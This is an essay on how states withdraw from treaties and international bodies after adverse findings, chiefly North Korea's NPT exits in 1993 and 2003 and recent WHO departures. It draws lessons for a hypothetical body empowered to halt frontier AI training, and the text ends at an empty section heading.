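# Withdrawal from international bodies after adverse findings, and what it means for an AI halt

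## Adverse findings, the right to leave, and what a body that halts AI would do

Governments create international bodies by treaty, and a government that has joined one can usually leave it. This is a problem for any body that polices its own members, because a state that is told to stop doing something can respond by leaving.

North Korea gave roughly that answer in 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons, had found signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea. In February its Director General demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. On 12 March it announced that it would withdraw from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. On 1 April the agency's Board of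 Governors still found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement, but the notice period for withdrawal had already begun.

A government ordered by an international body to stop training a powerful AI system could respond by leaving that body. No existing body has the power to give that order, though researchers have begun to draft agreements that would need one. How well it would work depends in part on how the threat of withdrawal would affect it. Since nobody has tried such a body, the evidence has to come from older ones that deal with other subjects, chiefly nuclear weapons and disease.

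### Accusing a state and declaring a danger

An *adverse finding* is a formal decision by an international body that a named state has broken its obligations, such as the IAEA board's decision of April 1993. The body may then make a *referral*, passing the finding to a body with more power, usually the UN Security Council, as the IAEA board did. An *emergency declaration* is a formal statement that a danger exists, made with or without accusing anybody. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) makes one when he declares an outbreak a public health emergency of international concern.

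North Korea announced its exit while a body was accusing it. The United States announced its departure from WHO in 2020 and again in 2025, although WHO had not accused it of anything. According to Giulia Bosi's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the United States complained that it paid too large a share of the budget, that WHO managed health crises badly, and that WHO had become political, to the point (in President Trump's view) of covering up China's responsibility for the COVID-19 pandemic. The China complaint should worry anyone designing a body with enforcement duties, because such a body can lose a member by being too soft on another country, as well as by being too hard on the member itself.

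### The law of leaving

*Exit* means a state's withdrawal from a treaty or an international organisation. An *exit threat* is a stated or understood readiness to withdraw if the body makes a finding or enforces it. The *notice period* is the time between when a state announces its withdrawal and when the withdrawal takes legal effect.

The United Nations' 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rules for withdrawal. Under Article 42, a state can withdraw only by a route that the treaty or the Convention provides. The two ordinary routes, set out in Article 54, are the treaty's own exit clause and the consent of all the parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

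Argentina's attempt to leave the WHO shows how much effect this rule can have in practice. The WHO Constitution has no exit clause, and on Bosi's reading of the drafting record, its drafters allowed for withdrawal only by a state faced with an amendment it could not accept. Argentina sought to leave anyway in March 2025. It relied on Articles 54 and 56, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (2026). WHO's Director-General advised in January 2026 that Argentina's notice "should not be accepted as effective". A month later, the Executive Board set that advice aside and sent forward a draft decision that Argentina had proposed.

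In May the World Health Assembly, where all the members sit, took note of Argentina's message and decided that no further action was desirable "at this stage", as reported in WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*, described the bargaining behind this: Paraguay wanted the Assembly to recognise the exit, and a bloc led by Norway wanted to keep things ambiguous. WHO has done this before. Seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, and the organisation listed them as "inactive members" until they came back, a history that Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026) retells. So fourteen months after the notice, Argentina's legal position was still unsettled. The rule against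 leaving had given WHO an argument, and a door to hold open, but no means of making Argentina take part. (The United States is a special case, because in 1948 it reserved a right to leave on a year's notice if it paid its dues.)

Under Article 70, withdrawal frees a state from further performance of the treaty only from the date the withdrawal takes effect, and it does not affect "any right, obligation or legal situation" that arose under the treaty before then. The state must therefore keep complying throughout its notice period, and a breach it committed as a member is still a breach after withdrawal. A rule that holds a state responsible after it leaves for what it did as a member is called *continuing liability*. Article 70 is only a default, so the parties can write a stronger or weaker rule into their own treaty.

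Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties matters at least as much for a halt as the better-known articles. It lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the notice takes effect, so the state can use the notice to bargain. North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, and the Biden administration rescinded the notice to leave WHO that Trump had filed in 2020.

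Article 60 sets out what the other parties may do about a serious breach, which includes repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow. They can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", any other party can also suspend it for itself. An AI halt would almost certainly be a treaty of that kind, since a state that stops training while a rival carries on falls behind. One unlawful departure could then lawfully release everyone else, a prospect that deters only states that want the halt to last.

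Article 62 also lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. The state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such an agreement might end, Finke (2026) finds it hard to predict what would meet this test, but gives one likely scenario, in which a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

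Article 4 limits the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. It entered into force in 1980, so it does not directly govern the NPT or the WHO Constitution of 1946. Its rules apply to older treaties only so far as they restate customary law, which binds states anyway. *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in LegaCarta's treaty database, credits the Convention with codifying "a large number of customary norms", which does not mean all of them. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so even under a new AI treaty, the Convention's rules would bind the United States only so far as they restate customary law.

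### The exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT has an exit clause, and later arms treaties have followed its pattern. Under Article X(1), a party may withdraw "if it decides" that "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers have put its country's "supreme interests" at risk (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It must give all other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

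The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the state that wants to withdraw, but other states can dispute its reasons. *Letter Dated 2 April 1993 Addressed to the Secretary-General* (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993) passed on a statement in which Russia, Britain and the United States, the three governments that keep the treaty's official copies, questioned whether North Korea's reasons amounted to extraordinary events. They urged North Korea to retract its withdrawal notice but did not declare it void.

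Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that leaving the treaty is not a free choice. Bunn had served on the American delegation that negotiated it. They compare the NPT with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which has the same "supreme interests" test but does not require a statement of reasons or mention the Security Council. (Nielsen and Simpson (2004) also trace the NPT clause to that earlier text.) When Brazil objected during the negotiations that the NPT's additions would limit withdrawal, the Soviet representative defended them by citing the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the negotiators meant the Council to examine a withdrawal and, if it threatened the peace, to delay or stop it.

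That history shows why the Council gets the notice. It is weaker support for the idea that Article X(1) makes leaving harder, because the Council's power to act against threats to peace comes from the UN Charter and would exist without the clause. The clause gives the Council information and three months to act on it. Any of the five permanent members can still veto action, and Bunn and Rhinelander themselves record that a divided Council ordered nothing in 1993 and did nothing in 2003, when North Korea announced its withdrawal again.

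Some NPT members have wanted stricter terms for withdrawal. In 2004 Germany proposed that a state in breach of the treaty, or even one accused of a breach, should not be able to withdraw. France proposed that a departing state should lose the use of nuclear materials and equipment it had acquired as a member. The preparatory meetings ended without consensus on either proposal.

Exit terms vary a good deal from treaty to treaty, as the examples below show. Most come from Finke's survey.

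| Treaty | Notice period | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Three months | "Supreme interests" test; reasons go to all parties and the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | "Extraordinary events"; statement to the Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | "Supreme interests" test; no role for the Security Council |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | Similar test; a state at war stays bound until the conflict ends |
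| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year | No exit in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No reason needed; minimum term of about 14 years |
| WHO Constitution (1946) | None set | No exit clause; the United States alone reserved a right to leave |

Whether three months' notice is long enough depends on the *breakout time*, which is how long a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it stops complying. If a withdrawing state complies until its notice period ends, other states have that period plus the breakout time to react, but if it stops complying on the day it announces its withdrawal, they have only the breakout time.

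### What a halt body would have to decide

A *halt body* would be an international body with authority to declare that frontier AI training (the training of the most capable models) must stop. None exists. In 2026, Finke described efforts towards even an international agreement as "still in very early stages".

A body that halts AI would first have to define forbidden training. Finke assumes a cap on the computing power that goes into a single AI system, usually measured as the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOPs), in a training run. Such a cap is fairly easy to state, but Finke points out that even one below today's usual levels would not stop AI from improving, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation. To halt progress, the body would have to keep lowering the cap or ban capabilities directly, such as a system's ability to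 copy itself without help. Nobody yet has a specification for such a ban that would hold up against developers trying to get around it.

The body would also have to decide when the danger had passed. Finke weighs several tests for this, and those that are easy to check tend to be poor. Anyone can count harmful incidents involving AI, but a period without incidents under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without it, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research is a more relevant test but much harder to agree on. Finke is cautious about handing over this decision and recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limits, which would take effect only if the member states accepted them.

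Deciding whether a particular state has broken the rules requires evidence that the other members trust. If the answer is yes, the result is an adverse finding and perhaps a referral.

A halt order would look like an emergency declaration, since it would announce a danger to everybody and need not accuse anyone. But in effect it would be closer to an adverse finding, because so few states train frontier models. Finke estimates that the United States leads, with China about seven months behind. An order addressed to the whole world would mostly bind those two members, whose exit would also do the most damage.

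### Three questions about credibility

The credibility of a body that halts AI depends on whether it will make an adverse finding, whether the target will obey, and whether other states will act if the target leaves.

The threat of exit can influence a board before it makes any finding. The governments on the board know that the accused state may leave, and they can soften the wording, delay the vote or never raise the matter. The threat does not always succeed, since the IAEA board voted in 1993 after North Korea had already given notice of withdrawal. But a finding that a board quietly dropped leaves little trace in the records, so this is the hardest of the three questions to study.

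A state that wants to ignore a finding can do so without leaving. Finke notes that the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had new climate plans due in February 2025, and that by September only 57 had submitted one. When members can disobey with so little consequence, few governments will bother to leave formally, so a low number of exits doesn't prove that members are complying.

The response of other states probably matters most, because it influences the other two. A government deciding whether to obey and a board deciding whether to accuse will both look at what happened to states that left. Finke deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the members cannot physically stop one another's AI development, and concludes that the main thing holding a great power to the agreement would be the damage to its reputation from breaking it.

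No single kind of evidence answers all three questions. Case records show who did what, in which order and for what stated reasons, but there are few cases and the dramatic ones get most of the attention. Counts of withdrawals across many organisations correct for that, but they miss threats to leave that succeeded without a withdrawal. Often only theory can address findings that a body never made, and its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions about what governments want. Draft AI agreements show which exit rules their writers would choose, but no state has yet tested one.

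## North Korea's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 to 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with power reactors. The treaty gave it eighteen months to bring into force its inspection agreement with the IAEA, known as a safeguards agreement, but it took more than six years. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), part of a history that the IAEA itself published, describes North Korea's attempts to attach political conditions during that time. (DPRK is short for the country's official name, the Democratic People's Republic of Korea.) The agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and eleven months later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

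### The plutonium that did not match

In May 1992 North Korea sent the agency its Initial Report, a list of all its nuclear material and installations. The list included a small 5-megawatt reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory" that was actually a reprocessing plant, built to separate plutonium chemically from used reactor fuel. North Korea also showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

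The inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the liquid waste from the laboratory. If North Korea had told the truth, both came from the same fuel and their isotopes (the variants of each element) should have been consistent. By July 1992 the agency could see that they were not. The waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared, the plutonium implied waste that it had not shown, and the analysis suggested several reprocessing operations instead of one. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, told the Security Council in April 1993 that the samples were "like two gloves which don't match", and that there ought to be two more gloves somewhere. He acknowledged that the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms (IAEA, 1993). The difference mattered because Fischer's figures for one of the bigger reactors imply that a warhead needs somewhere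 between four and ten kilograms.

Waste was easier to trace than plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which needs a purpose-built store. The agency had identified two possible waste stores. North Korea let agency officials into the first in September 1992, and they saw a one-storey building under military control. Satellite pictures from the time of its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures of the second site from that autumn showed something laid out like a waste store being covered with earth, with the access road removed and trees planted on top. Blix attributed the pictures to "a third party", which Fischer identifies as the United States.

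In December 1992 Blix asked for an informal visit with sampling, under a standing invitation from North Korea's minister, because the agency had never demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site and thought a visit would be easier to accept. A team of senior officials went to Pyongyang in January to press the request. The North Koreans refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. On 9 February Blix demanded a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allows when the information a state provides is not enough for the agency to do its job.

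### The notice came before the finding

| Date in 1993 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Blix demands access to the two sites |
| 25 February | The IAEA board endorses the demand, calling access "essential and urgent" |
| 12 March | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT |
| 18 March | The board confirms that the safeguards agreement remains in force |
| 1 April | The board finds North Korea in non-compliance and refers the case to the Security Council |
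| 11 May | The Security Council adopts Resolution 825 |
| 11 June | North Korea suspends its withdrawal, a day before it would take effect |

The withdrawal notice came twenty days before the finding of non-compliance, so it was a response to the demand for inspection. But North Korea expected the finding, which makes the notice a very plain exit threat. Its statement of 12 March predicted that if it refused the special inspection, the United States would charge it with non-implementation, take the matter to the Security Council and seek "collective sanctions". Most of that prediction was accurate.

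Sources disagree about how long the board gave North Korea to open the sites. Fischer says three months, but the resolution of 25 February, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), contains no such term. It called on North Korea to respond "without delay" and told Blix to report back within one month. On 18 March the board fixed its next meeting for 31 March, and the next day Blix cabled Pyongyang that without access by then he would have "no other choice than to report non-compliance". The Independent correctly gave 31 March as the deadline, although Blix's cable, not the board, made it one. Fischer may have been thinking of the NPT's three-month notice period, which ran from 12 March. The difference affects how we judge the board, because on Fischer's version it condemned North Korea nearly two months before the deadline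 it had set.

North Korea still had duties during the notice period, because the safeguards agreement lasts as long as a state is a party to the NPT. Blix therefore replied on 12 March that inspections must continue for three more months. North Korea answered that it could not receive inspectors. On 30 March it offered to consult about implementing the agreement, but repeated that special inspections were not open to discussion. Blix took the offer as an apparent admission that the agreement was still valid. The agency had won the legal argument about the notice period, but its inspectors still could not get into the sites.

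The IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993) records the board's findings that North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. Neither finding amounts to an accusation of building a bomb. The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, so once the members had agreed on that finding, they had little left to bargain over before the referral. Any pressure from North Korea's threat to leave the treaty therefore had to influence the finding itself.

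North Korea's threat to leave may have swayed some governments on the board. The board had adopted its February and March resolutions without a vote, but on 1 April, according to The Independent, China and Libya voted against and Pakistan was among those abstaining. Members had agreed on asking for access, but they split over accusing North Korea and referring it to the Security Council. It is impossible to tell from the vote whether China feared a withdrawal or simply disliked sending a neighbour to the Council.

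### North Korea's case

North Korea gave its reasons in the statement of 12 March and argued them at greater length a year later. In *Letter dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, Pak (1994), North Korea's ambassador to the UN, sent the Security Council a Foreign Ministry memorandum that combined political grievances with treaty law.

North Korea mainly accused the agency of partiality. The ministry said the agency's Secretariat had invented the inconsistencies and relied on forged intelligence from the United States, which it called a hostile power. It said the Secretariat had also leaked confidential findings to the United States and its allies. The ministry also complained of double standards, saying the agency had carried out more than a hundred rounds of inspections in other countries without making an issue of weapons programmes there, but had demanded a special inspection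 in North Korea after six rounds.

North Korea held that the sites were military, had nothing to do with nuclear work and lay outside the agency's authority. It expected that if it gave way, Washington would demand "the opening of one military site today and another tomorrow". This worry was not absurd, since the country was still formally divided and faced American forces.

North Korea based its right to leave on the NPT's exit clause, which lets a state withdraw when its supreme interests are in jeopardy. It argued that it had joined the treaty to be rid of the American nuclear threat, and that its parliament had approved the safeguards agreement on the premise that no government keeping the treaty's official copies would deploy nuclear weapons in Korea or threaten to use them. The United States had suspended Team Spirit, its joint exercise with South Korea, before inspections began, and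 resumed it in March 1993. The memorandum also cited Article 60 of the Vienna Convention against the agency, claiming that the Secretariat had committed a material breach of a bilateral treaty and that North Korea could therefore suspend that treaty in whole or in part.

The charge of partiality is weaker than it looks, because the agency found the mismatch itself. The pictures were American, as North Korea said, but the agency found the mismatch in samples that North Korea had handed over, before it had the pictures of the disputed sites. Blix answered the military objection by saying that placing military equipment on a site could not exempt it from inspection. He offered to negotiate arrangements that would protect genuine secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples. Exempting military sites would have encouraged states to put waste stores on them.

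Blix had no answer to the complaint about American threats, because the IAEA does not control American forces. Only the United States could make concessions on that, which partly explains why the bargaining soon moved out of Vienna. A body policing an AI halt would probably face both complaints together. Its best information about a hidden Chinese data centre might well come from American intelligence, and its best information about a hidden American one from Chinese intelligence. Each government would also have grievances against the other that the body could not resolve.

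### Resolution 825 and the suspended withdrawal

On 11 May 1993, in Resolution 825, the UN Security Council (1993) called on North Korea to honour its obligations under the treaty and to comply with its safeguards agreement as the board had specified on 25 February. It also asked Blix to continue consulting and urged other governments to help find a solution. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. China had opposed the referral in Vienna and could have vetoed the resolution, but it had little reason to because the text contained no penalty for refusing. Fischer writes that the Council decided "to invite" North Korea to comply.

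He considers this perhaps the most serious part of the affair. In January 1992 the Council's members had said they would take "appropriate measures" if the agency notified them of violations. When the agency notified them of one fifteen months later, they responded only with a request to North Korea.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. On 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, it persuaded North Korea to "suspend the effectuation" of it. According to Fischer, North Korea also agreed to normal inspections of the seven sites it had declared. It did not agree to open the two sites it had hidden, or revoke its notice of withdrawal, which would have restored its position as a full party.

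North Korea claimed a "unique status", under which it was neither fully bound by the treaty nor out of it. In its memorandum of April 1994, it argued that the safeguards agreement depended on the treaty, and so had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, when the withdrawal would have taken effect. It would admit inspectors only as a gesture of goodwill, and only for the "continuity of safeguards", which meant changing the tapes in surveillance cameras, checking seals and confirming that nothing had moved. North Korea said it would keep this status until the United States dropped its hostile policy and the agency dropped its bias.

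The IAEA never accepted North Korea's claim to a unique status. It held that the safeguards agreement applied in full, and a draft resolution before its General Conference in 1993 described North Korea as having "widened the area of non-compliance" by refusing scheduled inspections. The agency still made the limited visits, in May and August 1993, because otherwise it would have lost track of the declared plutonium as well. North Korea cited those visits as proof that the agency had recognised its status. It also quoted American officials as saying that they understood the unique status and wanted only the technical requirements met. Those quotations come from one side of the dispute, but they fit a familiar pattern in which a state treats each compromise that keeps inspectors in the country as evidence that it owes nothing more.

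By December 1993 Blix was reporting that the limited visits no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the declared plants. In March 1994 North Korea admitted a team but refused two tests at the reprocessing plant, one of which involved taking swabs from the sealed boxes where technicians handle plutonium. It objected that the swabs related to the earlier dispute over the Initial Report. The board found North Korea in further non-compliance on 21 March, and ten days later the Security Council again called on it to let the inspectors finish.

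### The reactor core and the exit from the IAEA

A dispute over the fuel in the 5-megawatt reactor turned a stalemate into a crisis. North Korea maintained that the core was the original one. If it was not, an earlier load of fuel had been removed, and North Korea could have separated plutonium from it. Inspectors could check by measuring the fuel rods during unloading and working out how long each had been in the reactor. In 1994 the agency proposed a way of unloading that would preserve this evidence. North Korea rejected the proposal in May and unloaded the fuel hastily and in no useful order, which made the core's history nearly impossible to reconstruct.

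On 10 June 1994 the IAEA board concluded that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" and cut off all technical assistance except medical aid. This was the first finding in the affair to bring a penalty. North Korea responded on 13 June by withdrawing from the IAEA, which it had joined in 1974.

North Korea's withdrawal from the IAEA had very little legal effect, because its duty to accept inspections came from its safeguards agreement, which was tied to the NPT and not to IAEA membership. A new treaty could copy that arrangement, so that a government that leaves the organisation still has to accept inspections. In practice, however, North Korea announced that it no longer had to let the inspectors work, and the agency could only disagree, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

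On 16 June the United States proposed that the Security Council impose increasingly severe sanctions in stages. North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war, and the American government considered military action. Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang on 17 June to see Kim Il Sung, the country's founder and ruler, and returned with an offer. North Korea would not refuel the reactor or reprocess the fuel it had just removed if the United States would discuss recognition, a promise not to attack and access to American reactor technology. Kim died soon afterwards, but formal talks opened in Geneva in August.

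### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle the 5-megawatt reactor, the two larger reactors under construction, the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant. IAEA inspectors would stay on site to verify the freeze. North Korea would remain a party to the NPT, but the agreement did not mention North Korea rejoining the IAEA.

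In return, the United States promised to organise the supply of two modern 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 and an estimated cost of $4 billion. It also promised heavy fuel oil to replace the energy lost to the freeze, easier trade, steps towards diplomatic relations and formal assurances against the use of American nuclear weapons. South Korea had not signed the agreement, but according to later reports its share of the reactors' cost was more than $2 billion, with Japan and the United States covering most of the rest.

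Inspection of the two disputed sites came last. North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement only when "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived. Contemporaries expected this to take at least five to seven years, but construction did not begin until February 2000, and an April 2002 schedule put the arrival of the first key components in mid-2005, more than twelve years after Blix's original demand.

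Even that date was optimistic. The agency had calculated in September 2000 that verifying the Initial Report would take three to four years, so its inspectors would have had to start by mid-2002 to finish in time. North Korea would not discuss a programme of work. Seventeen rounds of technical talks produced no progress on the key issues, and the last meeting was in November 2001.

### A delay or a freeze

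Critics of the Framework in the United States argued that North Korea had received two reactors, a supply of oil and a path to recognition for stopping something it should never have started, and that other governments would notice. On this reading, the threat to leave helped North Korea delay inspections. In February 1993 the board had called access to the two sites "essential and urgent". Nobody had inspected them by the time the freeze ended in December 2002, and the agency has never been able to verify the Initial Report.

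Defenders of the episode can point out that North Korea verifiably halted its plutonium production between 1995 and 2002, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*. The larger threat was the 50-megawatt reactor, which was due for completion in 1995 and, by Fischer's estimate, could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. If it had opened on time and run for only half the period of the freeze, it would have made enough for 20 to 40 warheads. This is an upper estimate, since the reactor might have been late and the reprocessing plant might not have kept up, but even a tenth of that would have been serious. On this second reading, the board's finding led indirectly to eight years without new plutonium.

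Both readings describe something that happened, because the finding was about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated and the freeze was about what it would do next. According to Fischer, the United States decided that it could live with not knowing how much North Korea had, but could not accept further separation, even if the plutonium was declared and inspected. The freeze went further than anything the board had asked for, because the NPT allows members to separate plutonium under safeguards. Washington obtained this new obligation but gave up quick enforcement of one North Korea already had.

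The agency's finding seems to deserve little of the credit for the freeze. It put the problem before the Security Council, and without the agency's chemical analysis the United States would have had a weaker case. But on its own the finding led only to Resolution 825, which changed nothing at the two sites. The freeze came sixteen months after North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and followed the destruction of evidence in the reactor core, a proposal for sanctions, a real risk of war and an offer of about $4 billion.

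The effect of the exit threat is also easy to overstate. North Korea refused access to the sites before it gave notice and kept refusing after it suspended the notice, so it might have obtained the same delay by refusal alone. It is reasonable to credit the notice itself with two effects. It set a date, 12 June 1993, by which the United States had to negotiate or see the treaty lose a member. Once suspended, it also gave North Korea a legal pretext for limiting inspections while nominally remaining in the treaty. The second effect was probably more useful to North Korea, because the limited visits left inspectors unable to settle what had happened earlier, and the hasty discharge of the reactor's fuel then destroyed much of the evidence.

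A body enforcing an AI halt could face the same choice between investigating past violations and preventing new ones. Suppose it suspects a member of a secret training run, the member threatens to leave, and the other governments settle for a verified stop to new training. They would not know what the member had already trained. This would be worse than not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had, because a fixed quantity of plutonium can supply only a limited number of warheads, while the files that make up a trained AI model can be copied as often as their owner likes.

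## North Korea's departure in 2003 and what followed

The 1994 Agreed Framework held for eight years, then collapsed in about three months. In early October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told North Korean officials that the United States had evidence they were running a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enrichment can produce material for a bomb without a reactor or a reprocessing plant, so inspectors watching the frozen plutonium plants could easily have missed it. On 16 October the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to the programme.

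It is still unclear what North Korea admitted. According to the International Peace Institute, North Korean officials appeared to confirm the American charge and later denied it. By 2010 North Korea openly said it was developing enrichment, which makes the charge more believable but does not show how far the work had got in 2002.

The IAEA faxed Pyongyang on 17 and 18 October to ask for information and offer a meeting, and got no reply. In November, before the agency had established the facts, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium through which the United States and its allies supplied the oil and were building the reactors under the Framework, concluded that North Korea had violated both the Framework and the NPT, and stopped the oil from December. The IAEA's board was more careful. On 29 November it told North Korea to reply and cooperate, and said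 only that a covert enrichment programme "would constitute a violation" of its commitments.

On 12 December North Korea wrote to Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as the agency's Director General, saying it would lift the freeze the next day because oil deliveries had stopped. ElBaradei asked it to leave the seals and cameras alone until experts could arrange a move from the freeze to normal inspections. On 22 December North Korea began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

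The oil shipments were part of what kept inspectors at the plutonium plants, so stopping them over a suspected uranium programme left the agency unable to monitor a plutonium programme that it knew to be frozen. Still, it is hard to see how the United States could have gone on shipping oil to a government it had just accused of cheating.

On 6 January 2003 the IAEA board called on North Korea to cooperate "fully and urgently", and warned that it would otherwise be in further non-compliance. Four days later, before the board had made an adverse finding, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. Its 1993 announcement had also come after the demand but before the finding. By 10 January the inspectors had been gone for two weeks, so the agency lost its access while North Korea was, even by its own account, still in the treaty.

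### One day's notice

North Korea said its withdrawal would take effect on 11 January, one day after the announcement. It argued that it had served all but one day of the NPT's three-month notice period in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal, and that it was now lifting the suspension. (Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, put the suspension on the 89th day. Counting from 12 March to 11 June gives 91 days out of 92, but either count leaves one day.) Bunn and Rhinelander point out that the one-day notice gave the Security Council only that day to deal with the first departure in the treaty's history.

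The argument has some support in the wording of 1993, when North Korea said it was suspending its withdrawal and the United States accepted that word to end the crisis. But the Vienna Convention provides only for revoking a notice of withdrawal, not for suspending one, and the NPT provides for neither. Bunn and Rhinelander treat the June 1993 statement as a revocation, which would mean that North Korea had to start a new notice period in 2003.

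North Korea's theory would also let any party give notice once, suspend it on the last day, and remain one day from withdrawal for as long as it liked. The notice would no longer give the other parties time to react, which is its purpose. A notice must also include a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind it. If the 1993 notice was the one that took effect, then North Korea's stated reasons for leaving were a military exercise and a dispute over inspections, both ten years old by then.

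The objections seem right, but they made almost no practical difference. A full three months' notice from 10 January would have ended on 10 April. The Security Council took up the matter on 9 April, when it expressed "concern" and said that it would keep following developments. The Council would have had those three months to act if it had treated North Korea's one-day notice as void, and it let them pass.

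### From the exit to the first sanctions

On 12 February 2003 the IAEA board declared North Korea in further non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council for the second time in ten years. The board did not need to decide whether North Korea was still a party, because North Korea had cut the seals and expelled the inspectors in December. ElBaradei told reporters that "chronic non-compliance" had left the agency with few options, according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003). He called for "zero tolerance" of states that defied safeguards, but said he did not expect the Council to seek sanctions. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

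He was right about the Council for more than three and a half years.

| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal | 0 |
| 12 February 2003 | IAEA board refers the case to the Security Council | 33 |
| 9 April 2003 | Security Council expresses "concern" | 89 |
| 9 October 2006 | First nuclear test | 1,368 |
| 14 October 2006 | Security Council adopts Resolution 1718 | 1,373 |

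Bunn and Rhinelander blame the Security Council's inaction on disagreement among its five permanent members, chiefly China and the United States, though they admit that the discussions were private. They also note that the NPT gives its other parties no procedure or authority to respond when the Council does nothing. The treaty has no standing assembly or executive, and the IAEA is not a party to it.

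Talks between North Korea, China and the United States grew in August 2003 into the Six-Party Talks, which added South Korea, Japan and Russia. In February 2005 North Korea said it had nuclear weapons and suspended its participation in the talks. Later that year it removed more fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor, enough by analysts' estimates for one to three devices. In September 2005 it promised in a joint statement to abandon its weapons and return to the NPT. The parties fell out almost at once over what they had promised about light-water reactors, and over American action against a bank in Macao that held North Korean funds.

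One defense of the Council's restraint is that it left room for these talks. But before the test, the talks produced a promise that North Korea did not keep, and North Korea made plutonium in the meantime.

North Korea's nuclear test of 9 October 2006 was small, probably under a kiloton. Five days later, and three years and nine months after North Korea left the NPT, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give binding orders. The resolution imposed sanctions, including embargoes on some goods and equipment, and demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and to inspections. The Council had also condemned North Korea's missile launches that July. It never penalised the withdrawal itself, and the International Peace Institute describes it as reticent on the subject.

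Inspectors later returned, and in July 2007, after another round of the Six-Party Talks, the IAEA confirmed that North Korea had shut down five facilities. North Korea received fuel oil and got back the money frozen in Macao. It had not rejoined the NPT, so the inspectors were there by political agreement, and they left when the agreement failed. The agency removed its seals from the reprocessing plant in September 2008 at North Korea's request, and its staff left the country in April 2009. North Korea tested a second nuclear weapon in May, and the Security Council imposed more sanctions in Resolution 1874.

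### Whether North Korea is still a party

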